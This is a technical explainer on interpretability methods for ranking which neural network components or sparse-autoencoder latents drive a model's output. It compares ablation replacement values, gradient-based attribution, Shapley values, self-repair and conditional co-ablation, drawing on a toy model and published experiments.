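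Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can do damage. In deletion, later layers lose information about the input that they needed. In what they call spoofing, the replacement adds information of its own, which might make the model treat the input as a different one or might conflict with the rest of the model's state, producing a combination that never arose in training. An importance ranking is supposed to measure deletion, but an ablation effect includes both.

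In the toy model, b and c might be nearly equal on every prompt in the training data. Setting b to 0 while c stays at 0.9 would then create a state the model had never been in. The formula still works in that state because it takes the maximum, but a real network might produce nonsense, which would make b look important for the wrong reason.

Zero is a natural replacement value for most SAE latents, since they are off on nearly all tokens. It is a poor choice for anything that is normally far from zero, including an SAE latent that is active on almost every token. The rogue coordinate in XLNet averages 180, so setting it to zero puts the model in a much more unusual state than setting it to 170 would.

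Mean ablation keeps a latent's average contribution and removes only the part specific to this input. The result depends on which prompts go into the average. Guo and colleagues average over prompts from the same task, while Dupre la Tour and Mossing average over a large general set. If every prompt in the set compares two decimals, a latent for "this is a comparison" will already be near its mean on the failing prompt. Ablating it will then have close to zero effect even if the failure depends on it, and only a broader average would reveal that dependence.

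Mean ablation can also set a latent to a value it never takes. For example, a latent that is 0 on half of all prompts and 10 on the other half has a mean of 5. The mean of a rarely active SAE latent is close to zero, so mean ablation and zero ablation have nearly the same effect where the latent was active. But mean ablation also activates the latent slightly everywhere else.

Resample ablation replaces a latent's value with its value on another prompt, so the replacement is always a value the model really produces. It measures what the score would have been if this latent had responded to a different input. However, the replacement also carries information about that other input. Suppose a is 1.3 on the other prompt. The toy score rises to 3.9 + 2 − 1 = 4.9, for an effect of −0.9, and the latent that contributes most to the wrong answer appears to count against it. A single draw is therefore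 not very informative. Averaged over many draws, the effect of a returns to 0.6, the same as under mean ablation, because a enters the score linearly.

Counterfactual ablation replaces an activation with its value on a prompt chosen to differ in one respect. Li and Janson describe a task in which GPT-2 completes "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. The counterfactual prompt changes the first year so that it ends in 01, which makes nearly any completion valid. The rest of the sentence is the same, so the inserted activation is unlikely to conflict with the model's other activations.

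For 9.8 versus 9.11, a counterfactual could be 9.8 versus 9.7, which replaces "11" with "7" and keeps the same number of tokens. Comparing the two would show which latents carry the second number, but not what the prompt's format contributes, because both prompts have the same format. Sandoval's results suggest that the format matters a great deal. Taking values from the format that works would test its effect, but then the tokens no longer line up and it's unclear which position to copy from. Li and Janson similarly complain that researchers have mostly used counterfactuals on toy tasks where suitable pairs are easy to build.

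### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson's own proposal is to replace the component with whichever constant does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(Mₐ(x), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the model's original prediction on input x, and Mₐ(x) is its prediction with the component set to a. L measures how far apart the two predictions are, and E averages over prompts from a task. The paper argues that this average loss shows how well the model could have done without the component's information. If another constant gives a higher loss, the extra loss must come from the constant itself, because both constants delete the same information.

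No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower expected loss than a*. If the replacement is drawn at random, such as a value from another prompt, its expected loss is the average of the losses of the constants it could be, which can't be lower than the smallest of those losses.

The toy model shows how a* can differ from the mean. Suppose c is always 0.9, b is 0 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half, and the loss is the squared change in score. The term 2 max(b, c) is then 1.8 on half the prompts and 2 on the rest. Setting b to its mean, 0.5, makes the term 1.8 on every prompt, for an average loss of 0.02. Setting b to 0.95 makes it 1.9 and halves the loss to 0.01, the lowest any constant can achieve. For latent a, which enters linearly, the optimal constant is the mean.

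The variable b never takes the value 0.95. Optimal ablation guarantees the least damage on average but can still produce an unnatural state, and Li and Janson accept that some spoofing can remain.

They compared the replacements on indirect object identification, a task in which GPT-2 Small is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and should answer "John". They ablated each attention head and each block of neurons, and measured the loss. Their counterfactual prompts used different names. They regard counterfactual ablation as the best of the earlier methods where it is possible, so they checked how closely the other methods reproduced its ranking.

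| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Value from another prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

The optimal constant has to give a lower loss than zero or the mean, so the last column is useful mainly for the size of the difference. For the median component, zero-ablation gave nine times the loss of optimal ablation. By Li and Janson's argument, nearly all of the damage came from choosing zero as the replacement value. The correlation of 0.590 matters more for a ranking, since it means that zero-ablation put many components in a different order. However, these components were whole heads and blocks, for which zero isn't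 a normal value. Zero-ablation should cause less of this damage in sparse latents, which are usually zero.

The choice of replacement can also make important components harder to distinguish in a ranking. Li and Janson gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and hid the subject by replacing its token embeddings (the model's initial vectors for the tokens). They then restored the original output of five neighbouring attention layers at a time at the last token, and measured how much of the lost probability of the right answer this recovered. When they hid the subject with random noise, the usual method, the best group of layers recovered 20.2 percent and groups in the middle of the model averaged 7.0 percent. With an optimised constant, the best group recovered 42.6 percent and the middle groups averaged 1.7 percent, which made the important layers much easier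 to identify.

Optimal ablation takes much more compute than the alternatives. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts each constant at the mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps of 20 prompts, stopping early if the loss on separate validation prompts hasn't improved for 150 steps. Each component can therefore need up to 20,000 prompts, each with a forward and a backward pass. This is manageable for GPT-2 Small, which has only 156 heads and blocks, but an SAE with 32,768 latents could need 655 million prompts.

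Optimal ablation only makes sense over a varied set of prompts, which is a problem when debugging a single answer. With only one prompt in the average, the best constant is the original activation, which changes nothing and gives a loss of zero. The loss also has no sign, the same weakness as KL divergence. Using a* as the replacement value r in step 3 fixes the missing sign, because the output score is signed.

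Zero is a sensible default replacement value for SAE latents. For neurons, raw coordinates and latents that are nearly always active, the mean over a broad set of prompts is safer. Repeating the ablation with a second replacement value takes little compute for the top 20 or so dimensions. If a dimension ranks high under only one of the two values, the investigator should find out why before basing an explanation on it.

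### Estimating effects from gradients

Many rankings involve too many latents or prompts for exact ablation. The usual alternative estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as an activation changes. Write F(z) for the score as a function of one latent's activation, with everything else fixed. Near the current value, F is roughly a straight line:

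F(r) ≈ F(z) + F′(z)(r − z)

The ablation effect is F(z) − F(r), so rearranging gives

effect ≈ F′(z)(z − r)

A latent dimension's score is the gradient multiplied by the difference between its activation and the replacement value. With zero-ablation, the replacement value is zero, so the score is the gradient times the activation. Researchers call this method attribution, or attribution patching.

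The saving comes from how a network computes gradients. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient g of the score with respect to the residual stream at every position. Moving a latent's activation by one unit moves the stream by its decoder direction d, so by the chain rule the gradient for that latent is the dot product g · d. Summing over positions t gives

effect ≈ Σ (gₜ · d)(zₜ − rₜ)

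After one forward and one backward pass, each additional latent costs only a few dot products. Two million latents are no longer a problem.

On the toy model, the gradients and estimates are as follows.

| Latent | Gradient | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The estimates for a and d are exact because both enter the score linearly. The estimate for b is ten times too large. As b falls from 1 to 0.9, the score falls by 2 per unit of b. Below 0.9, c is larger than b, so lowering b further has no effect. The gradient measures only the slope at the starting point, so the estimate doesn't account for the bend at 0.9.

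A small change in the input can also reorder these estimates. If c were 1.01 instead of 0.9, the estimate for b would drop to 0 and the estimate for c would rise to 2.02. The true effects would be 0 and 0.02, so neither latent would matter much on its own.

The gradient without the activation answers another question. Imagine a fifth latent that would add 10 points per unit but is off on this prompt. It has the largest gradient of all and an attribution of zero. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend gradients for finding latents that could push a model towards a completion, and attribution for finding latents that did push it there. They therefore advise computing attribution on completions that the model itself produced. (Their full method takes the difference in attribution between a bad completion and a good one.)

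### Integrated gradients

If the slope changes between the current value and the replacement, one fix is to average the slope over the whole distance. This is the idea behind integrated gradients:

effect = (z − r) × average of F′ between r and z

For a single latent this is exact, because by the fundamental theorem of calculus, adding up a function's slope over an interval gives the total change. For b, the slope is 0 from 0 to 0.9 and 2 from 0.9 to 1, so the average slope is 0.2, which gives the correct effect of 0.2.

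In practice, the average is taken over a limited number of points. With ten evenly spaced midpoints (0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95), only the last lies above 0.9, so the average is again 0.2. With four midpoints, the highest is 0.875, so the estimate is 0.

Integrated gradients help most when the score has flattened out. Dupre la Tour and Mossing give the example of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly level at both ends. Suppose the score is the probability of the wrong token, only two tokens are possible, and one latent contributes the whole logit difference of 7. The probability is 0.999, and removing the latent would lower it to 0.5. The slope at the top of the curve is only 0.0009, so the plain gradient estimate of the latent's effect is 0.006, while the true effect is 0.499. Averaging the slope between these two points gives the right answer. Using the logit difference as the score avoids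 this plateau, but there are others inside the network.

Averaging the slope separately for each latent takes several passes per latent, while exact ablation takes only one. A faster version moves all the latents in a layer together from their replacement values to their actual values and computes the gradients for all of them at each step, so the whole dictionary takes only a dozen or so passes.

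This version does not correct the estimate for b in the toy model. If all four latents rise together from zero, b stays ahead of c, so b's gradient is always 2 and its estimate is again 2. The estimates do add up to the full change in the score (3 + 2 + 0 − 1 = 4), unlike the effects of single ablations. Integrated gradients along a shared path correct for curves and plateaus, but not for one latent substituting for another.

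### Why activation statistics aren't enough

The coordinate in the introduction's example predicts the output perfectly but has no effect on it. Guo and colleagues prove the broader result that, in general, no statistic computed only from recorded activations and scores determines the effect of an intervention.

The reason is that data only show how the model behaves where the data lie. Take two prompts and two coordinates, x and y. The first prompt has x = 0 and y = 1, with a score of 0. The second has x = 2 and y = 1, with a score of 4. One model that fits is

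score = 2x

and another is

score = 2x + 5(y − 1)

The two models give identical scores on both prompts. Setting y to zero has no effect in the first model and an effect of 5 in the second. Replacing the 5 with any other number, positive or negative, would fit the scores equally well. Correlations, significance tests and regressions computed from these two prompts would be the same in every case.

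More prompts narrow the possibilities, but a residual stream has thousands of coordinates. Guo and colleagues compared prompts that shared a task, an answer and a length, with at most eleven test prompts in each group. Eleven points can differ in at most ten independent directions. In each of the four models, a median of over 99.9 percent of a steering edit's length lay outside these directions. A larger dataset would cover more directions, and the result doesn't rule out good guesses based on assumptions about how the model behaves in the remaining ones. Anyone with access to the weights can compute the gradient instead of guessing.

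Guo and colleagues also explain why a linear probe disagrees with the gradient. Part of the gap comes from curvature, because the probe fits one slope across prompts while the gradient is local to each prompt. Another part comes from correlated coordinates, because the probe's slope for a latent includes the influence of coordinates correlated with it. Ablations add a further part, because the size of the edit varies between prompts and can vary with the model's sensitivity.

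The probe is sometimes more accurate than the gradient. Guo and colleagues illustrate how the two differ with a toy example in which an activation is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the rest, and the score is the activation squared divided by 4. Zero-ablation lowers the score from 1 to 0 on half the prompts, so the average score drops by 0.5. The probe's slope of 0.5 happens to imply the correct drop, while the gradient estimate is 1.

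### How well gradient estimates predict real ablations

The experiments cover GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE on one middle layer. The eleven tasks include addition, subtraction, giving antonyms, and naming capitals, languages and birthplaces. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts to select latents and another 1,755 to test them. The score was the log-probability of the correct answer, so the experiments measured what supports right answers and did not directly examine failures.

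They selected candidate latents with FDFI, the statistical method from the Turkish example in the introduction, and zero-ablated them one at a time. The introduction gave how often, overall, the gradient and the probe predicted the direction of the effect. The correlations below, averaged over tasks, measure how well each predicted the size of the effect.

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Correlation with true effect, gradient | Correlation with true effect, probe |
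|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The correlations matter more for a ranking than the signs do. In the Gemma models, the gradient nearly always showed whether a latent helped or hurt, but it was a much less reliable measure of how much. An estimated ranking for these models is therefore good for shortlisting latents, but their final order is doubtful.

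The probe read only the last token. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected latents had a noticeable gradient estimate but a probe prediction of roughly zero, almost always because they were never active at that token. This problem nearly disappeared in a follow-up that averaged over positions, but the probe prediction and the gradient estimate still differed in sign for 16 to 54 percent of latents, depending on the model and the type of average. The follow-up compared the probe with the gradient estimate rather than with real ablations, but it suggests that reading only the last token was not the probe's only problem.

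The gradient estimates were good in the Turkish example. For the top-ranked latent, the predicted rise in the log-probability of "Turkish" after removal was 0.012, in units of the task's standard deviation, and the actual rise was 0.015. For the 23rd-ranked latent, the predicted rise was 0.224 and the actual rise was 0.201. For ten latents selected by gradient and removed together, the predicted rise was 0.479 and the actual rise was 0.381. The estimate for a group is the sum of the individual estimates, so it doesn't account for interactions between the latents.

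Guo and colleagues also steered the models by adding or subtracting a multiple of a latent's direction at the final token. With tiny steps, the gradient matched the direction of the response in all 380 cases and its size almost perfectly. This mainly confirms that the calculation is correct, because a gradient is by definition the response to a tiny step, and these steps typically changed the probability of the answer by less than a tenth of a percent.

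Larger steps are more informative. One test measured how often each method picked the candidate latent with the strongest response per unit of steering, across 28 combinations of model and task. Random choice would succeed in 3.3 of the 28 on average.

| Size of steering step | Gradient picks the strongest latent | Probe picks the strongest latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 28 | 2 |
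| 10 standard deviations | 17 | 2 |
| The latent's maximum activation | 16 | 1 |
| 2 × maximum | 10 | 3 |
| 5 × maximum | 5 | 3 |

At five times the maximum activation, the gradient estimate was off by more than half for 65 to 74 percent of the FDFI-selected latents, and using it to pick the strongest one was barely better than chance. At the maximum activation, it was off by that much for 4 to 24 percent. Zero-ablation never moves a latent further than its own activation, so it stays within the range where gradients work fairly well. Strong steering goes beyond that range, so anyone planning to steer a model hard should test the latents at that strength.

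A final test compared sets of up to ten latents chosen by different methods, ablating each set on prompts not used to choose it. The gradient-based sets had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by probe coefficient in all 28 combinations. They also had larger effects than FDFI's sets in 23 of the 28, but the uncertainty was too wide to tell which of the two methods was better. FDFI is also purely statistical, so activation data can evidently yield good candidates even though they can't establish what an intervention will do.

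### Activation against gradient on question answering

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, compared two rankings more directly. Their method, GradSAE, ranks latents by gradient times activation, averaged over the prompt's tokens. The baseline ranks them by average activation alone. They tested both on Gemma 2 9B Instruct with questions about short passages, keeping only questions the model answered correctly. They then zeroed the top latents from each ranking at every token and counted how many answers still matched exactly.

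| Latents removed | Exact matches, activation ranking | Exact matches, gradient ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| Top 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| Top 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| Top half of active latents (about 51) | 53.4% | 30.6% |

Removing the ten latent dimensions ranked highest by activation broke about one answer in twelve, while removing the ten ranked highest by gradient broke almost half. The gap was wider in later layers. At layer 31, removing the top half left 69.5 percent of answers intact under the activation ranking and 6.5 percent under the gradient ranking. The gap was smaller but in the same direction for an SAE on Llama 3 8B Instruct.

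They also measured how much the top half of each ranking changed between questions about the same passage, which is more useful for debugging. With the activation ranking, 90 percent of the latents in the top half stayed the same, compared with 50 percent for the gradient ranking. The activation ranking depends mostly on the passage and hardly on the question, so it would be a poor way to find out why the model got one of those questions wrong.

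The experiment covers only one kind of task, includes only correct answers, and lacks a comparison with an exact ablation ranking. A latent that the model needs to write any sensible answer would also score well on this test. Still, Guo and colleagues reached much the same conclusion with different tasks and a different measure of damage. Together, the two papers are strong evidence against ranking by activation when gradients are available.

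### Combining estimates with exact ablation

The practical approach is to use gradients to choose candidates and exact ablation to rank them. An investigator might estimate the effects of all the latents, then run exact ablations on the 200 with the largest estimated effects, positive or negative. This takes 200 forward passes per prompt and corrects errors like the one for b.

Ablating only the shortlisted latents misses any whose effects the gradient estimate wrongly puts near zero, as can happen on the flat part of a sigmoid. To look for these, the investigator can also ablate the most active of the latents with small estimates, plus a random sample of the rest. If any of them have large effects, the shortlist is unreliable, and integrated gradients or a full exact ranking would be worth the extra time.

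When exact ablation contradicts a large estimate, both numbers are worth recording. The estimate for b falls from 2 to 0.2, which can mean that b never mattered much or that another latent compensates when b is removed.

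## Dimensions that duplicate or offset one another

In the toy model, whose score includes the term 2 max(b, c), removing b alone lowers the score by 0.2, removing c alone leaves it unchanged, and removing both lowers it by 2. A ranking by single ablations would put b far below a and give c no importance, although half of the score of 4 depends on the pair.

The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, here 2 − 0.2 − 0 = 1.8. A positive interaction means that the latents at least partly duplicate each other. The interaction is negative when the output depends on having both latents. If the term were 2 min(b, c), with both activations at 1, removing either latent or both would lower the output by 2. The interaction would be 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, because the separate effects count the same drop twice.

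### Dividing a shared effect

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among its members. A latent's Shapley value is the drop in score when it is removed, averaged over all possible orders of removing the latents one after another.

| Order of removal | Drop when b goes | Drop when c goes |
|---|---|---|
| b, then c | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| c, then b | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.1 | 0.9 |

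Latents a and d each have the same effect whatever the order of removal, so their Shapley values are 3 and −1, respectively. The four values add up to 4, the drop from removing all four latents. Shapley values always add up to the total drop. Integrated gradients along a shared path also added up to 4, but the value for c was zero.

For any number of latents, the Shapley value of latent i is

φᵢ = average over orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

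where S is the set of latents removed before i, and v is the ablation effect of a set. In a random order of 50 latents, the number removed before i is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 49. Half of the average therefore comes from a model that has already lost about half or more of these latents, and its behaviour may say little about the failure in the intact model.

Fifty latents have about 10¹⁵ subsets, so investigators sample random orders instead. Each order takes 50 forward passes. At the 100 passes per second assumed earlier, 200 orders would take 100 seconds. With all 1,250 latents active on a 25-token prompt, 200 orders would take about 42 minutes.

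Shapley values also don't show what kind of interaction two latents have. When b and c are both 1, each latent gets a Shapley value of 1 whether the term is 2 max(b, c) or 2 min(b, c). Yet removing one latent leaves the max term unchanged and reduces the min term from 2 to 0. Anyone choosing which latents to remove therefore needs the effects of removing them singly and jointly, as well as their Shapley values.

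### How later components offset an ablation

Latent c was already active before anyone removed b. In a deep network, later components can also partly restore the output by changing what they compute after an ablation. This effect, called self-repair, can make an important component look minor.

To measure it, researchers compare a component's direct contribution to a logit with the change in that logit after an ablation:

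self-repair = change in logit − change in the component's direct contribution

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an attention head that directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

A small change to the toy model produces the same pattern. Suppose d is in a later layer that sets it equal to a. Removing a takes away its direct contribution of 3, but d also falls to zero and stops subtracting 1. The ablation effect of a is therefore 2, and the self-repair is 1.

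McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied offsetting between layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared its direct contribution to the model's top answer with the effect of ablating the layer, which meant replacing its output with values from other prompts. They expected ablation to do at least as much damage as losing the direct contribution, since it could also break later layers, but it did less for most prompts and layers.

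In "The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations", removing an attention layer often caused one later attention layer to increase its contribution. This is the Hydra effect, named after the monster that grew new heads. Late blocks of neurons, which normally push down the model's top answer, also pushed it down less. For middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70 percent of the drop in that answer's logit.

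Earlier researchers had suspected that self-repair was caused by dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity. But the Chinchilla model showed self-repair despite being trained without dropout, so dropout is not a necessary cause. McGrath and colleagues warned that self-repair is a problem for any automated search that picks components by ablation effect. They added that compensation is usually incomplete, so these searches can still detect some effect.

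Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair more widely, ablating individual attention heads on ordinary training text in several model families. They found it in many later layers, but it was noisy. It could restore nearly all of a given head's lost contribution on one token and hardly any on another. On some tokens, the correct token's logit even rose after the ablation.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size, in a step called LayerNorm (or the similar RMSNorm). Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. If no later component changes its output,

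change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

where S is the size before the ablation and S′ the size after it. Suppose a token's logit is 14 above the vocabulary average, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.28 − 0.51 = −0.23, so a 2 percent rescaling hides more than half of the head's contribution.

The same formula gives another reason to use a logit difference as the output score. If the difference is 1.5 and the head contributed 0.5 to it, the change is 0.03 − 0.51 = −0.48. Rescaling hides almost none of the head's contribution because the difference it multiplies is small.

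Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate the share due to LayerNorm at 30 percent, though they describe it in one place as a share of the head's direct contribution and in another as a share of the self-repair. The effect also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small model, the residual stream shrank on every token they examined when they replaced the output with zeros, and on 91 percent of them when they used values from other text.

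They also traced some self-repair to individual neurons that partly cancel an earlier head's contribution, as d does in the modified toy model. Removing the head also removes some of this cancellation. A few neurons often accounted for much of this self-repair, but which neurons did so varied with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16 percent of tokens.

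Rushing and Nanda nevertheless thought that many rankings would survive, because importance is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few components matter far more than the rest. If two components contribute 10 and 1, and self-repair hides 70 percent of the larger contribution, the remaining 3 still ranks first. Someone who wants to know only which components matter doesn't need the exact sizes.

This argument works well for averages over many prompts but is weaker for a single failure. If the contributions are 1.2 and 0.4, the same 70 percent reduction lowers the larger to 0.36 and reverses the order. Rushing and Nanda warn that borderline components can end up on the wrong side, and that self-repair can be complete or excessive on narrow sets of prompts, which would include a single failing prompt.

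### Whether the compensation was already there

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that an ablation just releases this opposition. On this account, nothing switches on in response to damage, although the name "self-repair" suggests otherwise. They think self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had doubted.

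In one study, four language models judged whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner with one changed fact, and the score was the logit margin for the right verdict. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, accounted for 53 to 57 percent of this margin.

Their main idea is to treat every replacement value for a core neuron as a dose. Let a(x) be its activation on a prompt and a(x′) its activation on the partner prompt. Their midpoint is m, and the contrast is Δ = a(x′) − a(x). Replacing the activation with v gives a dose of

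λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, a dose of 0 stops the neuron from distinguishing between true and false, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's activation. Setting the activation to zero can produce very different doses, as some invented values show.

| Activation on the prompt | Activation on the partner | Dose from setting it to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | −1 |
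| 6 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | −11 |

In the third row, zero-ablation strengthens the original signal because low activation meant "this verdict" on that prompt, and zero is lower still. In the last row, the neuron barely distinguishes between the two prompts, so setting it to zero takes it far outside the range of its activations on them. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but it can give large doses when the contrast is small.

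The first row is typical of an SAE latent that is active on the failing prompt and off on its partner. Zero-ablating such a latent is the same as substituting the partner's value, which is another reason to consider zero a safer replacement for sparse latents than for neurons. With a matched pair of prompts, two forward passes are enough to check the dose for a planned ablation.

Ahmad and colleagues next measured how much each of a set of later directions contributed to the verdict as they changed the dose. They replaced a direction's activation with its value on the partner prompt, applying the mirror-image dose there, and recorded the loss of margin. For doses between −1 and 1, the contribution E followed a straight line:

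E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution at a dose of 0, and γ is the sensitivity to the core's signal. A direction with a negative γ is a counterweight, which contributes more as the signal weakens. A direction with a positive γ is a relay. If own is 0.2 and γ is −0.5, the direction contributes −0.3 in the intact model, 0.2 at a dose of 0, and 0.7 at a dose of −1. An investigator who tested only the intact model and a dose of −1 would see the contribution change from negative to positive and might conclude that the direction had switched on.

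Of the 81 directions the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Fifty-two of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5, where the typical error was 9 percent of a direction's range. Directions whose input weights aligned more closely with what the core writes to the residual stream tended to have steeper slopes (a rank correlation of 0.73). This is evidence that the connection exists in the weights before any ablation.

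These results don't show that all self-repair works this way. The experiments with the four models cover one task, measured at one token, and the straight line holds only within the natural range of activations. The test doses lay between the fitted ones, so other smooth curves might have predicted them as well. The ratio of counterweights to relays may differ for other directions, since Ahmad and colleagues chose directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

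They found that normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent. The two numbers are hard to compare because swapping an activation for its partner's value doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream, while removing a head usually does.

The argument about measurement is more convincing than the claim that there is a single mechanism. If the dose differs between prompts, the amount of self-repair will also differ, even when the model's connections are fixed. This may explain some of the noise in earlier studies.

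A latent that offsets another can appear in a ranking with a negative effect, like D in the introduction's example. Removing A and measuring D's effect again shows whether D offsets A in particular. If the effect shrinks towards zero, much of D's opposition depended on A, and the two belong together in the diagnosis. If the effect stays the same, D opposes the wrong answer for another reason.

### Ranking again after the first removal

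Scores computed on the intact model can also fail to reveal a duplicate. Suppose the toy model has a fifth latent, e, with the same activation as c, 0.9, but nothing in the model uses it. Both c and e have a gradient of zero and an ablation effect of zero, so no score built from activation, gradient and ablation effect can distinguish them. Removing b raises c's ablation effect to 1.8 but leaves e's at zero.

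Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that such cases exist and build a ranking method around them. Given a set S of components the investigator has already identified, the method works as follows.

1. Ablate each remaining candidate in the intact model and record the effect.
2. Remove S, and treat the resulting output as the new starting point.
3. Ablate each candidate again with S still missing.
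4. Rank the candidates by how much their effects grew.

In the toy model, with S containing only b, the growth is 1.8 for c and zero for a, d and e. Subtracting the original effect keeps a from ranking first just because its effect was already large. The growth also includes interactions of every order between the candidate and S, so the candidate doesn't have to be tested with each member of S separately. Neuron Shapley (2020) is broader in scope, averaging a neuron's effect over many different removed sets instead of identifying what replaces one particular set.

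The method takes two forward passes per candidate latent, plus two for setup. For 1,250 latents that is 2,502 passes, or about 25 seconds at 100 passes per second. Someone who already has a single-ablation ranking needs to run only half of these passes.

Gong and colleagues measure an effect by the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the model's original probabilities. This requires no label for the right answer, but it discards the sign of the effect. Subtracting the two signed ablation effects, as in the toy example, makes more sense for debugging.

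Their main test was indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, the name-completion task that Li and Janson also used. Earlier research had identified three attention heads that copy the name to the output, plus eight backups. Removing the three main heads lowers the margin between the names only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as one would expect from the individual effects.

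Gong and colleagues checked how well different scores identified the eight backup heads among 141 candidates. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head.

| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation, intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method, intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the main heads | 0.758 |
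| Growth in ablation effect | 0.941 |

With only eight backups to find, a few false positives can crowd the top of the list even when the AUC is 0.941. Average precision, which gives more weight to the top ranks, was 0.557, compared with 0.098 for the best gradient method in the intact model. The ranking is a good shortlist of candidates that still need to be checked.

A control experiment suggests that the method detects backups for these particular heads and not just signs of general damage. Gong and colleagues chose 16 other sets of three heads whose removal disturbed the model about as much as removing the original three did. When they used these sets as S, the AUC averaged 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. Holding LayerNorm's scaling fixed raised the AUC for the correct set to 0.983, so rescaling had obscured the backups.

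They also tested whether the selected heads carry out the repair. After removing the main heads, they froze the top eight candidates at their original outputs so those heads couldn't respond. The margin fell by a further 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a lot of variation.

The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied example. Across 12 cases covering four kinds of mechanism, growth agreed with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. All these tests used attention heads, so it is still unclear whether the method works as well for SAE latents. A version that estimates both effects with gradients would be practical for a large dictionary, and it reached an AUC of 0.938 on the GPT-2 heads.

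The results fit the idea of standing counterweights fairly well. The backup heads already added 0.57 directly to the margin in the intact model, and 1.68 after the removal. Their response also grew as Gong and colleagues removed more of the main heads. On the same task, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test followed the straight line, all with negative slopes. "Dormant" may therefore be too strong a word for many backups. The distinction makes little difference to the procedure, because a backup with a small effect in the intact model is easy to miss whether it is inactive or just weak.

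### Removing random subsets

Conditional co-ablation needs a first set to remove. COAR (component attribution via regression), which Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, introduced, does without one. It removes many random subsets of components, records the output score each time, and fits a linear regression:

score ≈ b + w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + ... + wₙkₙ

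The variable kᵢ is 1 if component i was present in that run and 0 otherwise. The fitted weight wᵢ estimates how much the component adds to the score, averaged over runs in which various other components were missing. Sorting the weights ranks the components for one input.

Shah and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. Its components were 22,720 convolutional filters, small pattern detectors that the network slides across an image. In each run, they set the weights of a random 5 percent of the filters (1,136) to zero and recorded the margin between the correct class and the strongest wrong one. They then used the fitted regression to predict the margin for new random subsets of the same size.

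The predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true margins, compared with 0.34 for the sum of single-ablation effects. These correlations correspond to about 42 and 12 percent of the variance. On a smaller network with 2,306 filters, the correlation was 0.74 when 10 percent of the filters were missing in both training and testing. It fell to 0.68 when 15 percent were missing in testing.

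The ResNet-50 regression used 100,000 forward passes for each image, about 4.4 times as many as ablating every filter once. Shah and colleagues report that COAR still did better than the alternatives with two to five times fewer passes. With five times fewer, it would use 20,000 passes, slightly fewer than ablating each filter once.

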